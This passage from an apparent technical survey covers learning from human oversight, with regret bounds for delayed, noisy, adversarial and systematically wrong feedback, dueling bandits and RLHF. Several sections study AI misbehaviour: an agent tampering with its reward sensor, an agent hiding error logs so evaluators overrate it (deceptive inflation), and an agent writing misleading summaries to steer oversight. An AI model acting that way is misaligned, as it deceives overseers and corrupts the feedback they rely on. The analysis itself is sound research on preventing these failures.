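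*Sharp bounds on the price of bandit feedback* (Feng, Geneson and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that makes r decisions before hearing whether all of them were correct. It covers the realizable case, in which one of the N candidate rules is always right. For each request, the learner follows the majority of the surviving rules that agree with its earlier answers in the same batch. At least a fraction 1/2^r of the surviving rules then agree with all its answers, and these are eliminated if the verdict is "no", meaning that at least one answer was wrong. The number of batches with an error is therefore below 2^r·ln N. It is also below N, because every "no" removes at least one rule. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes errors in at most 221 batches of five decisions, or 1,023 batches of ten. For threshold rules, the first bound is nearly the best possible when N is large enough.

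Seeing the whole batch before answering helps a great deal with thresholds. Five scores allow only six patterns of answers, because a threshold rule that carries out one request must also carry out every request with a lower score. The learner can choose the most popular pattern, which lowers the bound to 41 faulty batches of five, or 76 of ten. *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (Geneson and Tang, 2024) also covers infinite classes. With two possible answers, its bound is about 2^r·ln r times the Littlestone dimension for large r.

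### When the overseer's wishes change first

Late corrections describe what the overseer wanted some time ago. Suppose every request has a score of 500, and a coin flip every 501 decisions determines whether the overseer applies rule 300, which refers the requests, or rule 700, which carries them out. With a delay of 500, the first correction from each period arrives just after that period ends. Any learner will therefore make 50,000 errors on average, while a comparator that changes rules with the overseer makes none. Without the delay, fixed share would have tracking regret of at most about 11,900.

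*Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under any algorithm, regret can grow in proportion to T if the delay is longer than the typical time between large changes.

When changes are slower, learning is possible, but delay greatly raises the regret bound. If 501 copies of fixed share take turns, the bound on tracking regret is about 22,500 for one change and 54,000 for ten, compared with 1,148 and 2,986 without delay. Wan and colleagues show that the worst-case regret is of the order of the square root of the product of the delay, the number of changes and T, so the effects of delay and change multiply.

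The order in which corrections arrive also matters. An old correction that arrives after newer ones can push the agent back towards a standard the overseer has abandoned. The bound of Wan and colleagues depends on the average delay if corrections arrive in order, but it may depend on the longest delay if they arrive out of order.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret guarantee that holds for every stretch of decisions at once, against a comparator that may change within the stretch. The guarantee's main term depends only on the delays within that stretch, so a month of slow reviews need not weaken the guarantee for the next month.

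### Judging by an early substitute

If the real outcome takes too long to appear, the overseer can judge by an earlier signal, such as a customer's first reaction. This shortens the delay, but the early signal may be wrong, possibly systematically.

Suppose the real outcome arrives after 500 decisions and the substitute after five. The copies of Hedge then have regret of at most 1,442 measured on the substitute, compared with at most 13,200 if they wait for the real outcome. If the two signals disagree on m decisions, the agent may make up to m more real errors than the substitute shows, and the comparator may make up to m fewer, so regret on the real outcome is at most 1,442 + 2m. This bound is lower than the one for waiting only if the signals disagree on less than about 5.9% of decisions.

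The substitute has to be more accurate over a longer period, because the average regret caused by delay shrinks as T grows, while a constant rate of disagreement does not. With ten million decisions, the substitute gives the better bound only if it is wrong less than about 0.6% of the time.

The agent can also use both signals. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) splits the prediction into two steps, from the item to the early signal and from the early signal to the outcome. The agent can learn from older items how early signals relate to outcomes, so it needs only the early signal for a new item. In the paper's analysis, this helps most when many predictions about the same new item are due before any outcome is known. In the experiments, a neural network based on this idea did as well as waiting for the outcome, even when the early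 signals were uninformative.

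## When feedback is noisy

An overseer may refer a request on Monday and carry out an identical one on Thursday. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the other answers and of what the agent does. Such errors average out over many answers, unlike those of an overseer who always misjudges the same kind of request.

### One wrong correction

A single wrong answer can make Halving delete the right rule. Suppose the right rule is rule 700, which carries out every request with a score below 700, and the overseer mistakenly answers "refer" for a request with score 500. Halving then deletes every rule above 500, including the right one, and the agent refers all requests with scores from 500 to 699. The next correct answer about one of these contradicts every remaining rule, which leaves the list empty. If 10% of answers are wrong, the right rule has less than a 10% chance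 of surviving 22 answers on which it could be deleted.

Hedge reduces the weight of rule 700 by only 2.3% after the mistake. A later correct answer about a similar request reduces the weight of the rules below it by the same percentage, which cancels the damage.

### From regret to true errors

Hedge's regret counts disagreements with the overseer's answers, including the wrong ones. If q = 0.1, even a perfect agent disagrees with about 10,000 of the 100,000 answers. The measure that matters is the number of *true errors*, the decisions where the agent departs from the right rule.

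A regret bound also limits the expected number of true errors. When the agent makes a true error, its answer differs from the overseer's with probability 1 − q, while the right rule's answer differs with probability q. Each true error therefore adds 1 − 2q to expected regret against the right rule, and correct decisions add nothing. The expected number of true errors is thus at most the regret bound divided by 1 − 2q.

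For Hedge, this increases the number of errors from 589 to about 736 at q = 0.1 and 2,940 at q = 0.4. At q = 0.5 the answers are coin flips, so no method can guarantee anything.

### A better bound for random noise

Hedge's usual learning rate protects it against any sequence of answers, and random noise is a much weaker opponent. Ben-David and colleagues show that with a learning rate of η = ½ ln((1 − q)/q), the expected number of true errors is at most

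(ln N)/(1 − 2√(q(1 − q))).

This doesn't depend on T:

| Error rate q | Wrong answers expected | Bound from regret | Bound for random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 736 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 25,000 | 1,177 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 40,000 | 2,943 | 343 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

At q = 0.1, the overseer gives 10,000 wrong answers and the agent makes at most 17 errors. A short proof of this bound compares every rule's weight with that of the right rule. At this value of q, η is about 1.1, so Hedge divides a rule's weight by 3 whenever the rule's prediction differs from the overseer's answer.

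- Take a request on which some rule disagrees with the right one. A correct answer divides the ratio of their weights by 3, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 3. On average the ratio changes by a factor of 0.9/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.
- Let R be the sum of these ratios over all rules. It starts at N and never falls below 1, because the right rule's own ratio is always 1.
- If a share p of the weight is on rules that disagree with the right one, the agent errs with probability p, and R shrinks on average by the factor 1 − 0.4p. So ln R falls by at least 0.4p in expectation.
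- In total, ln R can fall by at most ln N. The expected number of errors is therefore at most (ln N)/0.4, or 17.

The designers need only a rough estimate of q to set the learning rate. By the same calculation, an agent tuned for 10% noise still has a bound that doesn't depend on T as long as the true noise rate is below 25%. The noise rate may also vary from request to request, provided it stays below the assumed limit.

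*Robust Online Classification* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) extends this result to more general kinds of noise. The difficulty depends on how much the probabilities of the overseer's answers change when a different action is right. The measure of this change is the squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The paper's bound is of order (ln N)² divided by this distance, and for some classes no learner can do better than ln N divided by it.

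An answer can therefore be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a cautious overseer refers everything that should be referred, but also 60% of what should be carried out. A majority vote over repeated answers would fail on the second group. But an agent that knows this pattern can treat "refer" as weak evidence and "carry out" as proof. With weights chosen accordingly, it makes at most 31 errors, by the argument above.

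### Infinite classes and arbitrary errors

When the class is infinite, noise can keep the agent from ever completely stopping making errors, although they become rare. With perfect answers, a class of Littlestone dimension d allows at most d errors over any number of decisions. With random noise, Ben-David and colleagues replace ln N in their bound with d ln T, which for d = 10 and q = 0.1 gives about 288 errors in 100,000 decisions. They also prove that every learner must make on the order of d ln T errors for some infinite classes, such as the class of rules that each refer exactly d kinds of request out of infinitely many.

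If the wrong answers follow no random pattern, only the agnostic guarantee remains. The best possible regret is then of order √(dT), or about 1,000 for d = 10, ignoring constants. Noga Alon and colleagues proved this for two actions in 2021, removing a factor of √(ln T) from the older bound. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) proves the same rate for any number of possible actions, even infinitely many. This matters for an agent that writes replies, because it has far more than two possible actions.

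The proof, like the older one, uses a set of simulated learners as candidates. With two actions, a candidate can imitate a rule completely, but with unlimited actions that would take too many candidates. Instead, a candidate only has to be right on nearly all the decisions where the rule is right, since it can't do worse than the rule on decisions where the rule is wrong.

### Borderline cases

People are usually least consistent on borderline cases, so q is rarely the same for every request. With two actions, 1 − 2q is the *margin* that appeared in the guarantees of SAGE, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, which queries the overseer only when plausible models make different predictions.

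SAGE's regret bound, εT_ε + (ln N)/ε, comes from treating clear and borderline requests separately:

- T_ε requests have a margin of at most ε, and an error on one of these costs at most ε.
- On any other request, the agent errs only if its estimate of the margin is off by more than ε. The squared estimation errors on the requests it asks about add up to about ln N, so these mistakes cost at most about (ln N)/ε in total.

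The agent loses more when small margins are more common. With a margin of 0.8 on every request, the bound was about 9. If requests come at random from a fixed source and the share with a margin below ε is proportional to ε, regret is of order (ln N)^(2/3)·T^(1/3), or about 170. For thresholds, the agent then asks around 5,200 questions. With no limit on how many margins are small, regret is of order √(T ln N), or about 830.

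### Noisy demonstrations

Noise does much more harm in long episodes if the agent learns only from recorded demonstrations. Sekhari and colleagues construct tasks with episodes of H steps in which any such agent needs on the order of 2^H demonstrations, even though the overseer clearly favours the right action in every situation. For H = 100, that is more than 10³⁰ demonstrations.

The overseer's slips affect which situations the demonstrations cover. If the overseer takes the wrong action 10% of the time, only about one run in 38,000 has no slip in 100 steps. When a slip leads to situations that a good run would never reach, almost no demonstration shows the later steps of a good run. An agent that can ask questions avoids this problem, because it can work out the overseer's preferred first action from repeated answers, take it reliably, and then ask about the second.

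RAVIOLI, the version of SAGE for long episodes, works in this way. It keeps a separate model for each step, takes the action that model favours, and decides when to ask in the same way as SAGE. Its regret is measured against the policy the overseer would follow without slips. Let S_ε be the number of steps, over all episodes, on which that policy would face a situation with a margin of at most ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms of T, regret is at most

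H·S_ε + (H² ln N)/ε².

The bound on questions is the same, except that the eluder dimension multiplies the second term.

Only situations on the overseer's intended path count towards S_ε. A human driver may have no clear idea what to do in a skid, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee if good driving never leads to one. A DAgger-style analysis would need clear answers in every situation the agent reaches.

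With H = 100 and margins of at least 0.8, the bound is about 108,000. That is more than the most that could be lost in 1,000 episodes, but it averages only about 1.1 per episode over 100,000 episodes. Each unclear step adds H to the bound, so one in every episode is enough to make the guarantee worthless.

The method also works with several overseers who are good at different things, such as motorway, city and off-road driving. The comparator can then combine their judgments, for instance by taking the majority among those who are confident in the current situation. The second term of the bound is a sum over the overseers, so it is about three times as large with three overseers as with one.

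### Comparing two answers

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on human judgements, people typically see two answers and say which is better. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives the practical reason that comparing answers is easier than giving them absolute scores.

The standard model of these choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Every answer has a hidden score r, and the overseer prefers answer a to answer b with probability

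1/(1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))).

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 5 wins 99.3% of the time. The model therefore includes noise, which is greatest when the scores are close and the choice matters least.

Yisong Yue, Josef Broder, Robert Kleinberg and Thorsten Joachims introduced the corresponding learning problem, *dueling bandits*, in 2009. In each round, the learner picks two of K options and sees only which one wins. An option's shortfall is the probability that the best option beats it, minus 1/2. The regret in a round is the average shortfall of the two picks, so it is zero only if the learner picks the best option twice.

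For the running example, suppose the agent can write replies in ten styles. For each of 100,000 requests it drafts two replies, and the overseer chooses one. The best style beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the others are equally good.

Their Interleaved Filter algorithm finds the best style as follows:

1. Pick any style as the champion.
2. Compare the champion with each remaining rival in turn, again and again, and keep a separate record for each rival.
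3. If the champion has a clear lead over a rival, drop that rival.
4. If a rival has a clear lead over the champion, drop the champion and put the rival in its place. Start new records.
5. When only one style remains, use it for both drafts.

Taking turns keeps the best style in the comparison, either as the champion or as one of its rivals. If the champion were instead compared with a single rival until one had a clear lead, two equally poor styles could take up the rest of the run.

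A lead counts as clear when the share of wins after n comparisons differs from 1/2 by more than √(10.3/n). By Hoeffding's inequality, the agent then has a 99% chance of never dropping the better of two styles. A lead of 0.25 becomes clear within 660 comparisons. If the first champion is a poor style, replacing it adds at most about 1,400 to the regret. The best style then needs up to 660 comparisons with each of the eight others, which adds at most another 660. The total regret is at most about 2,060, compared with 25,000 for an agent that always shows two poor styles.

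Yue and colleagues prove that regret of order (K ln T)/Δ is unavoidable, where Δ is the best option's lead over the others. They also prove that their method achieves this rate in expectation. When the lead is smaller, each wrong choice adds less regret, but the lead takes longer to detect. If the lead may be arbitrarily small, the best possible worst-case regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

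### When one answer is far better than another

Learning can be harder when the answers being compared differ greatly in quality. Suppose the starting model's usual answer scores 0, a good answer scores 9, and the best scores 10. In a direct comparison, the best answer beats the good one 73% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons are enough to tell which is better. But if the agent compares each with the usual answer, the good one loses about once in 8,100 comparisons and the best about once in 22,000, so telling them apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons.

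If scores have a range of R, differences in the probability of winning can shrink in proportion to e^(−R). Earlier guarantees for RLHF therefore contained a factor that grows exponentially with R. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, showed that this factor can be avoided, though some researchers had suspected otherwise.

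The SE-POPO algorithm replaces the rival in stages. It first trains a policy to beat the starting model, then trains another to beat that policy, and so on for about R stages. Within a stage, the policy's shortfall in wins against the fixed rival is of order √(dT), where d is the number of features that determine preferences, plus a term for the penalty on moving away from the starting model. While the rival is much worse than the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time. A new policy that wins nearly as often must then be clearly better than the rival, so each stage raises the score by at least a fixed amount. Eventually the rival is good enough that a small shortfall in wins also means a small shortfall in score.

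The number of comparisons required to find a policy within ε of the best is of order d·R⁷·(ln N)/ε². The factor R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million, while e^R is about 22,000. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is linear in the d features, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general models.

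One experiment tested the choice of rival by training an eight-billion-parameter language model, with another model in place of human judges. After three rounds, the trained model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both answers in each training comparison came from the latest version, and 89.4% of the time when one came from the starting model. The difference is modest but in the direction the theory predicts.

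### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers usually penalize a policy for moving away from the starting model. The value of a policy is then its average score minus 1/η times its *KL divergence* from the starting model, so a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model.

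With this penalty, regret can grow only logarithmically with T. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a bound for numerical ratings, using an algorithm that deliberately explores uncertain answers. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* extended the result to comparisons with a simpler method, which Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse further:

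1. Find the candidate score function that makes the comparisons so far most probable.
2. Multiply each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(η × estimated score), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best penalized policy for the estimated scores.
3. Draw one answer from this policy and another from the starting model.
4. Ask the overseer which is better.

For N candidate score functions with values between 0 and 1, regret over T decisions is of order η·e^(2η)·ln T·ln(NT), with high probability. Regret grows this slowly because the penalty has two effects. The policy never stops choosing any answer entirely, so it keeps collecting evidence about all of them, and the average squared error of the estimated scores falls as 1/t after t comparisons. The penalty also makes the loss in penalized value near the optimum proportional to the squared error rather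 than the error. The loss per decision therefore falls as 1/t too, and adding it up over T decisions gives about ln T.

This regret is measured against the best *penalized* policy, which Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out deliberately keeps giving some worse answers. Suppose there are two possible answers, with scores of 0 and 1, and the starting model gives each half the time:

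| η | Worse answers the comparator gives in 100,000 | Factor η·e^(2η) in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,894 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 4,743 | 1,210 |
| 5 | 669 | 110,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.9 billion |

At η = 1, an agent can give the worse answer nearly 27,000 times and have no regret. Reducing the penalty improves the comparator but makes the guarantee much weaker.

The constants are also large. Wang and colleagues' proof gives them explicitly for numerical ratings. In that case, with 1,024 candidates and η = 1, the bound holds with 99% probability but is about 311,000, more than three times the number of decisions. It becomes useful only over many more decisions. After a hundred million, it is about 0.7% of the total.

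This regret counts only the answer drawn from the learned policy. Dueling-bandit regret would also count the answer from the starting model. If that answer had half the weight, it would add about 6,000 to the regret in the two-answer example at η = 1, an amount that would grow in proportion to T.

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that explores deliberately and avoids the exponential factor. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order ηE or √(ET), whichever is smaller, where E is the eluder dimension, so the guarantee returns to the familiar √T rate as the penalty weakens. In their simulations, which used numerical ratings, the greedy method did better under strong and moderate penalties, and the exploring algorithm did better under weak ones.

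Other penalties can have the same effect. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves logarithmic regret for a broad family of them when the overseer gives numerical ratings. If regret is measured without the penalty, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) guarantees regret of order √T, provided the data are sufficiently varied.

Kang proposes judging only the answer that the learned scores rank highest. If every candidate score function puts its best answer ahead of all others by some minimum amount, the total regret of these top answers stays below a fixed limit over any number of decisions. This measure suits a system that will eventually use only its top-ranked answer, but it doesn't cover the randomized answers the agent gives while collecting comparisons.

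### A limited number of altered answers

An adversary who chooses which answers to falsify does far more harm than random noise. Suppose the adversary can alter C = 1,000 of the 100,000 corrections in the running example, and the rest are right. Hedge, tuned for this case, has expected regret of at most 125 against the right rule. Each wrong answer Hedge gives adds one to its regret if the correction is genuine and subtracts one if it is altered. At most 1,000 wrong answers can fall on altered corrections, so at most 1,000 + 125 are expected on genuine ones, and the expected total is at most 2 × 1,000 + 125 = 2,125.

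In the worst case, every learner must make about half of these errors. The adversary can send 2,000 requests on which two rules disagree, with 1,000 corrections supporting each rule. The agent can't tell which rule is right, so it makes 1,000 errors on average. With random noise at q = 0.1, the agent receives ten times as many wrong corrections but makes at most 17 errors.

In comparisons, altered choices add to the ordinary noise. The agent with ten reply styles can guard against them by requiring a larger lead before it drops a style. Altering C comparisons changes the share of wins in n comparisons by at most C/n, so the agent adds C/n to the required lead. If C = 100, a lead of 0.25 becomes clear within 1,928 comparisons instead of 660, and the regret bound rises from about 2,060 to 6,020. Each altered comparison adds about 40 to the bound because the agent has to allow for all 100 in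 a style's record against each rival.

Qiwei Di, Jiafan He and Quanquan Gu proved a more general bound in 2024 for answers described by d features. If C of T comparisons are altered, regret is at most of order d√T + dC, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the range of scores, and no algorithm can do much better. Altered comparisons therefore make little difference to the rate until there are about √T of them, or 316 out of 100,000.

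## When feedback is systematically wrong

If an overseer misjudges the same kind of request every time, a learning algorithm cannot detect the mistake from the overseer's answers alone, however many it receives.

### Two worlds with the same feedback

In the running example, suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 requests have risk scores from 500 to 519, and the overseer refers all of them. The overseer's answers always match rule 500, which carries out requests with a score below 500. Now compare two worlds:

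- In world A, the overseer is always right, and so is rule 500.
- In world B, the right action on those 2,000 requests is to carry them out. Rule 520 is right, and the overseer is wrong about 2% of all requests.

The agent gets the same requests and the same answers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Whatever it does with one of the 2,000 requests is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its errors on these requests therefore add up to 2,000 across the two worlds, and in at least one world it makes 1,000 or more:

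| What the agent does with the 2,000 requests | Errors in world A | Errors in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the overseer | 0 | 2,000 |
| Flips a coin each time | 1,000 on average | 1,000 on average |
| Does the opposite | 2,000 | 0 |

The agent in the first row has zero regret in both worlds when regret is measured against the overseer's answers. The argument applies to any algorithm, and the number of errors grows in proportion to T if the overseer's blind spot keeps covering 2% of requests. Random noise does much less harm because it averages out.

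Following the overseer can still be better than ignoring it. If world B has a probability of 10%, following the overseer causes 200 expected errors, while flipping coins causes 1,000. Every true error is either a disagreement with the overseer or a case where the overseer was wrong, so the halving algorithm makes at most 10 + 2,000 = 2,010 true errors.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. The agent moves between states that each have a true reward between 0 and 1, but it sees only a reported reward, which may be false. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

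If any true reward function can occur with any pattern of corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same.

- The agent can't tell the two environments apart. If it earns G over T steps in the first, it earns T − G in the second.
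- Let M be the most and m the least that any agent could earn in the first environment. The most that any agent could earn in the second is then T − m.
- The agent's regret is M − G in the first and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

If an agent could earn anything from 0 to 100,000 over 100,000 steps, its regret is at least 50,000. The robot can't avoid this regret by baking cakes instead of using the shower, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

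An agent can have high regret even when very few reward readings are false. Everitt and colleagues consider an environment with n states, any of which may give a false reading, though at most two do. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. An agent that maximizes the observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.99 for 100 states, and so can a Bayesian agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize the true reward. After exploring, each agent settles on one state, and two false readings are enough to make that state the worst one and keep the agent from recognizing the best one.

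The agent learns about each state only while it is there, so nothing contradicts a false high reading. *Decoupled feedback* lets it learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether the robot should stand in the shower. Suppose at most q places give false information. The agent can then find all the true rewards, and its average regret goes to zero, if it can learn about each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, since the majority of those is always right.

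Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning may not meet this condition, because a human's action mainly gives information about nearby states. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent always perceives the human as choosing to stay in one state. The human may want to stay, or the agent may be misreading their actions in that state, and no other state provides evidence about which is true. If the agent considers misreading less likely, it stays in that state forever, and its regret is maximal if it is wrong.

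Another approach, *quantilization*, needs no extra data. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of taking the highest. This helps because falsely high readings attract an agent that maximizes observed reward. If at most a fraction c of states is corrupt and high rewards are common, average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √c)². For two corrupt states in 100, this is 0.26 instead of 0.99, and for one in 1,000 it is about 0.062. But this is regret per step, so even 0.062 allows a total of about 6,200 over 100,000 steps.

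### Preferences behind irrational choices

An agent that infers what people want from what they do must assume something about how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what the agent can learn without such an assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An overseer who refers every request with a score from 500 to 519 may have good reasons for caution or an irrational fear of those requests.

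Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Even knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward function. The ambiguities that Amin and colleagues studied in repeated inverse reinforcement learning mostly disappear if the agent sees enough different tasks, but this one remains. By the theorem on corrupted rewards, the agent's worst-case regret is again at least half the maximum.

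An obvious reply is that the agent should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that at least three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to take exactly the actions they take.
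- The person is perfectly irrational and wants to avoid every action they take.

Some explanations of a person's behaviour take only a few lines of code once the program contains a description of that behaviour. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter. Simplicity can't even distinguish a person's wishes from their opposites, because reversing both the true reward function and the planner's response to it produces the same behaviour and hardly lengthens the program.

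Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation would be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. Their formal results require a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest.

They see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Designers could build some of these into the agent and let it learn the rest from data. A guarantee would then depend on assumptions that behaviour alone can't confirm.

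If the form of the bias is known, an experiment may help detect it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users with confirmation bias, who give too little weight to bad results. Someone who only watches their choices can't distinguish a biased user in one world from an unbiased user in another. Giving the user a series of zero rewards makes it possible to tell the two apart.

### When the evaluator sees only part

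An overseer with sound judgement can still be systematically wrong if some of what the agent does is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in RLHF. The evaluator compares two runs by how good they expect each to be, given what they saw and their beliefs about the rest. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with unlimited data it learns how good a run looks to them.

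In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a skipped installation or a hidden failure. With some illustrative values:

| Outcome | True value | Log | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
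| Success | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Visible failure | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| Installation skipped | 0 | Empty | −2.5 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | Empty | −2.5 |

The evaluator values an ordinary attempt correctly, at 1 on average. It values an attempt with hidden errors at 1.75, although such an attempt is worth only 0.5, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. Hiding errors would stop looking better only if the evaluator thought that at least 80% of empty logs came from attempts with a hidden failure.

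Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must have at least one of two faults. One is *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. The other is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, it might print long, unwanted logs so that the evaluator doesn't suspect it of skipping a step.

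The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a lower true value than the truly best policy but a higher apparent value, so it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both.

Designers could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see by modelling the evaluator's beliefs, but even a perfect model and unlimited comparisons can leave some ambiguity. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the agent used it in 10% of such cases. If a is the value of success without the command and b is the value with it, designers can learn from the feedback only that 0.9a + 0.1b = 6. The true values, a = b = 6, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 5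 and b = 15, which would make hiding errors the better policy.

Sometimes the evaluator's beliefs and the structure of the task leave no such ambiguity, and small errors in modelling those beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach and proposes a way to make it less dependent on an exact model of the evaluator.

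### Overseers who disagree

With several overseers, there may be no single correct standard for the agent to learn. Suppose each request goes at random to one of two overseers, who apply rules 300 and 700, and scores are spread evenly. The overseers disagree about 39% of requests. If each handles half the requests, every rule from 300 to 700 contradicts their answers equally often, about 19,500 times in 100,000, so regret doesn't distinguish between these rules. If the second overseer handles 60%, rule 700 is the best single rule. A no-regret agent then adopts the second overseer's standard and contradicts the first about 15,600 times in 100,000.

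If the agent knows whose request it is handling, the comparator can be a pair of rules, one for each overseer. There are 1,024² pairs, so Halving's bound only doubles to 20 errors, and Hedge's regret bound rises from 589 to 833. This works if the agent can treat each overseer's requests differently, but not if the overseers have to share one decision.

When people only compare answers, their feedback may not reveal which answer is best on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user assigns every possible answer a value between 0 and 1 and makes noisy choices under the Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β measures how reliably a user chooses the answer they value more. RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's choices, and Gölz and colleagues describe this function as the preferences of a "mythical user".

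Suppose that β = 5 and there are 100 possible replies, one of which is special. A fifth of users value the special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value it at 0 and all others at about 0.1. When the special reply is compared with any other, the first group chooses it 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 38% of the time, so across all users it wins half the time. Any other pair of replies is also a tie, so one comparison per user does not reveal which reply is special. The special reply is worth 0.2 on average across users, and any other is worth about 0.08. A learner that can only guess therefore achieves, on average, less than half the value of the special reply.

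Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best possible average value and the one achieved the *distortion* of a method. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The bound on distortion is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. It rises as people's choices become more reliable because those choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a random mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time, achieves this bound in the limit of unlimited data. The distortion of RLHF is at least about twice as high for large β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model.

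The exponential result may be too pessimistic about practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with a limit on the size of rewards. It finds that RLHF can be nearly as good on average as the best possible model if the answers people compare come from the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

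A method can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm that uses each user's group memberships to achieve the bound of Gölz and colleagues for many overlapping groups at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 with this algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning.

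The proven bound is much weaker at realistic sizes. Suppose there are ten groups that each include at least 10% of users, four possible answers, β = 5 and 100,000 comparisons. If the best fixed choice for a group is worth 0.5 to its members, the 99% guarantee is below zero, so it is uninformative.

People may also misreport their preferences to influence the result. Suppose an agent averages the thresholds requested by ten overseers, nine of whom ask for 500. The tenth wants 550 and can get it by asking for 1,000. If the agent used the median instead, the threshold would stay at 500. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method for pairwise comparisons that uses medians to reduce the incentive to misreport.

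### Feedback that the system influences

In the running example, a blind spot that covers 2% of requests can lead to at most 2,000 wrong answers, as long as the agent can't affect which requests fall into it. But suppose the agent writes the summaries the overseer reads, and a misleading summary can make any decision look right. The disputed set may then include all 100,000 decisions, in which case the two-worlds argument shows that the agent makes at least 50,000 errors in one of the worlds. Ordinary regret also doesn't measure this harm, because it treats the influenced feedback as fixed.

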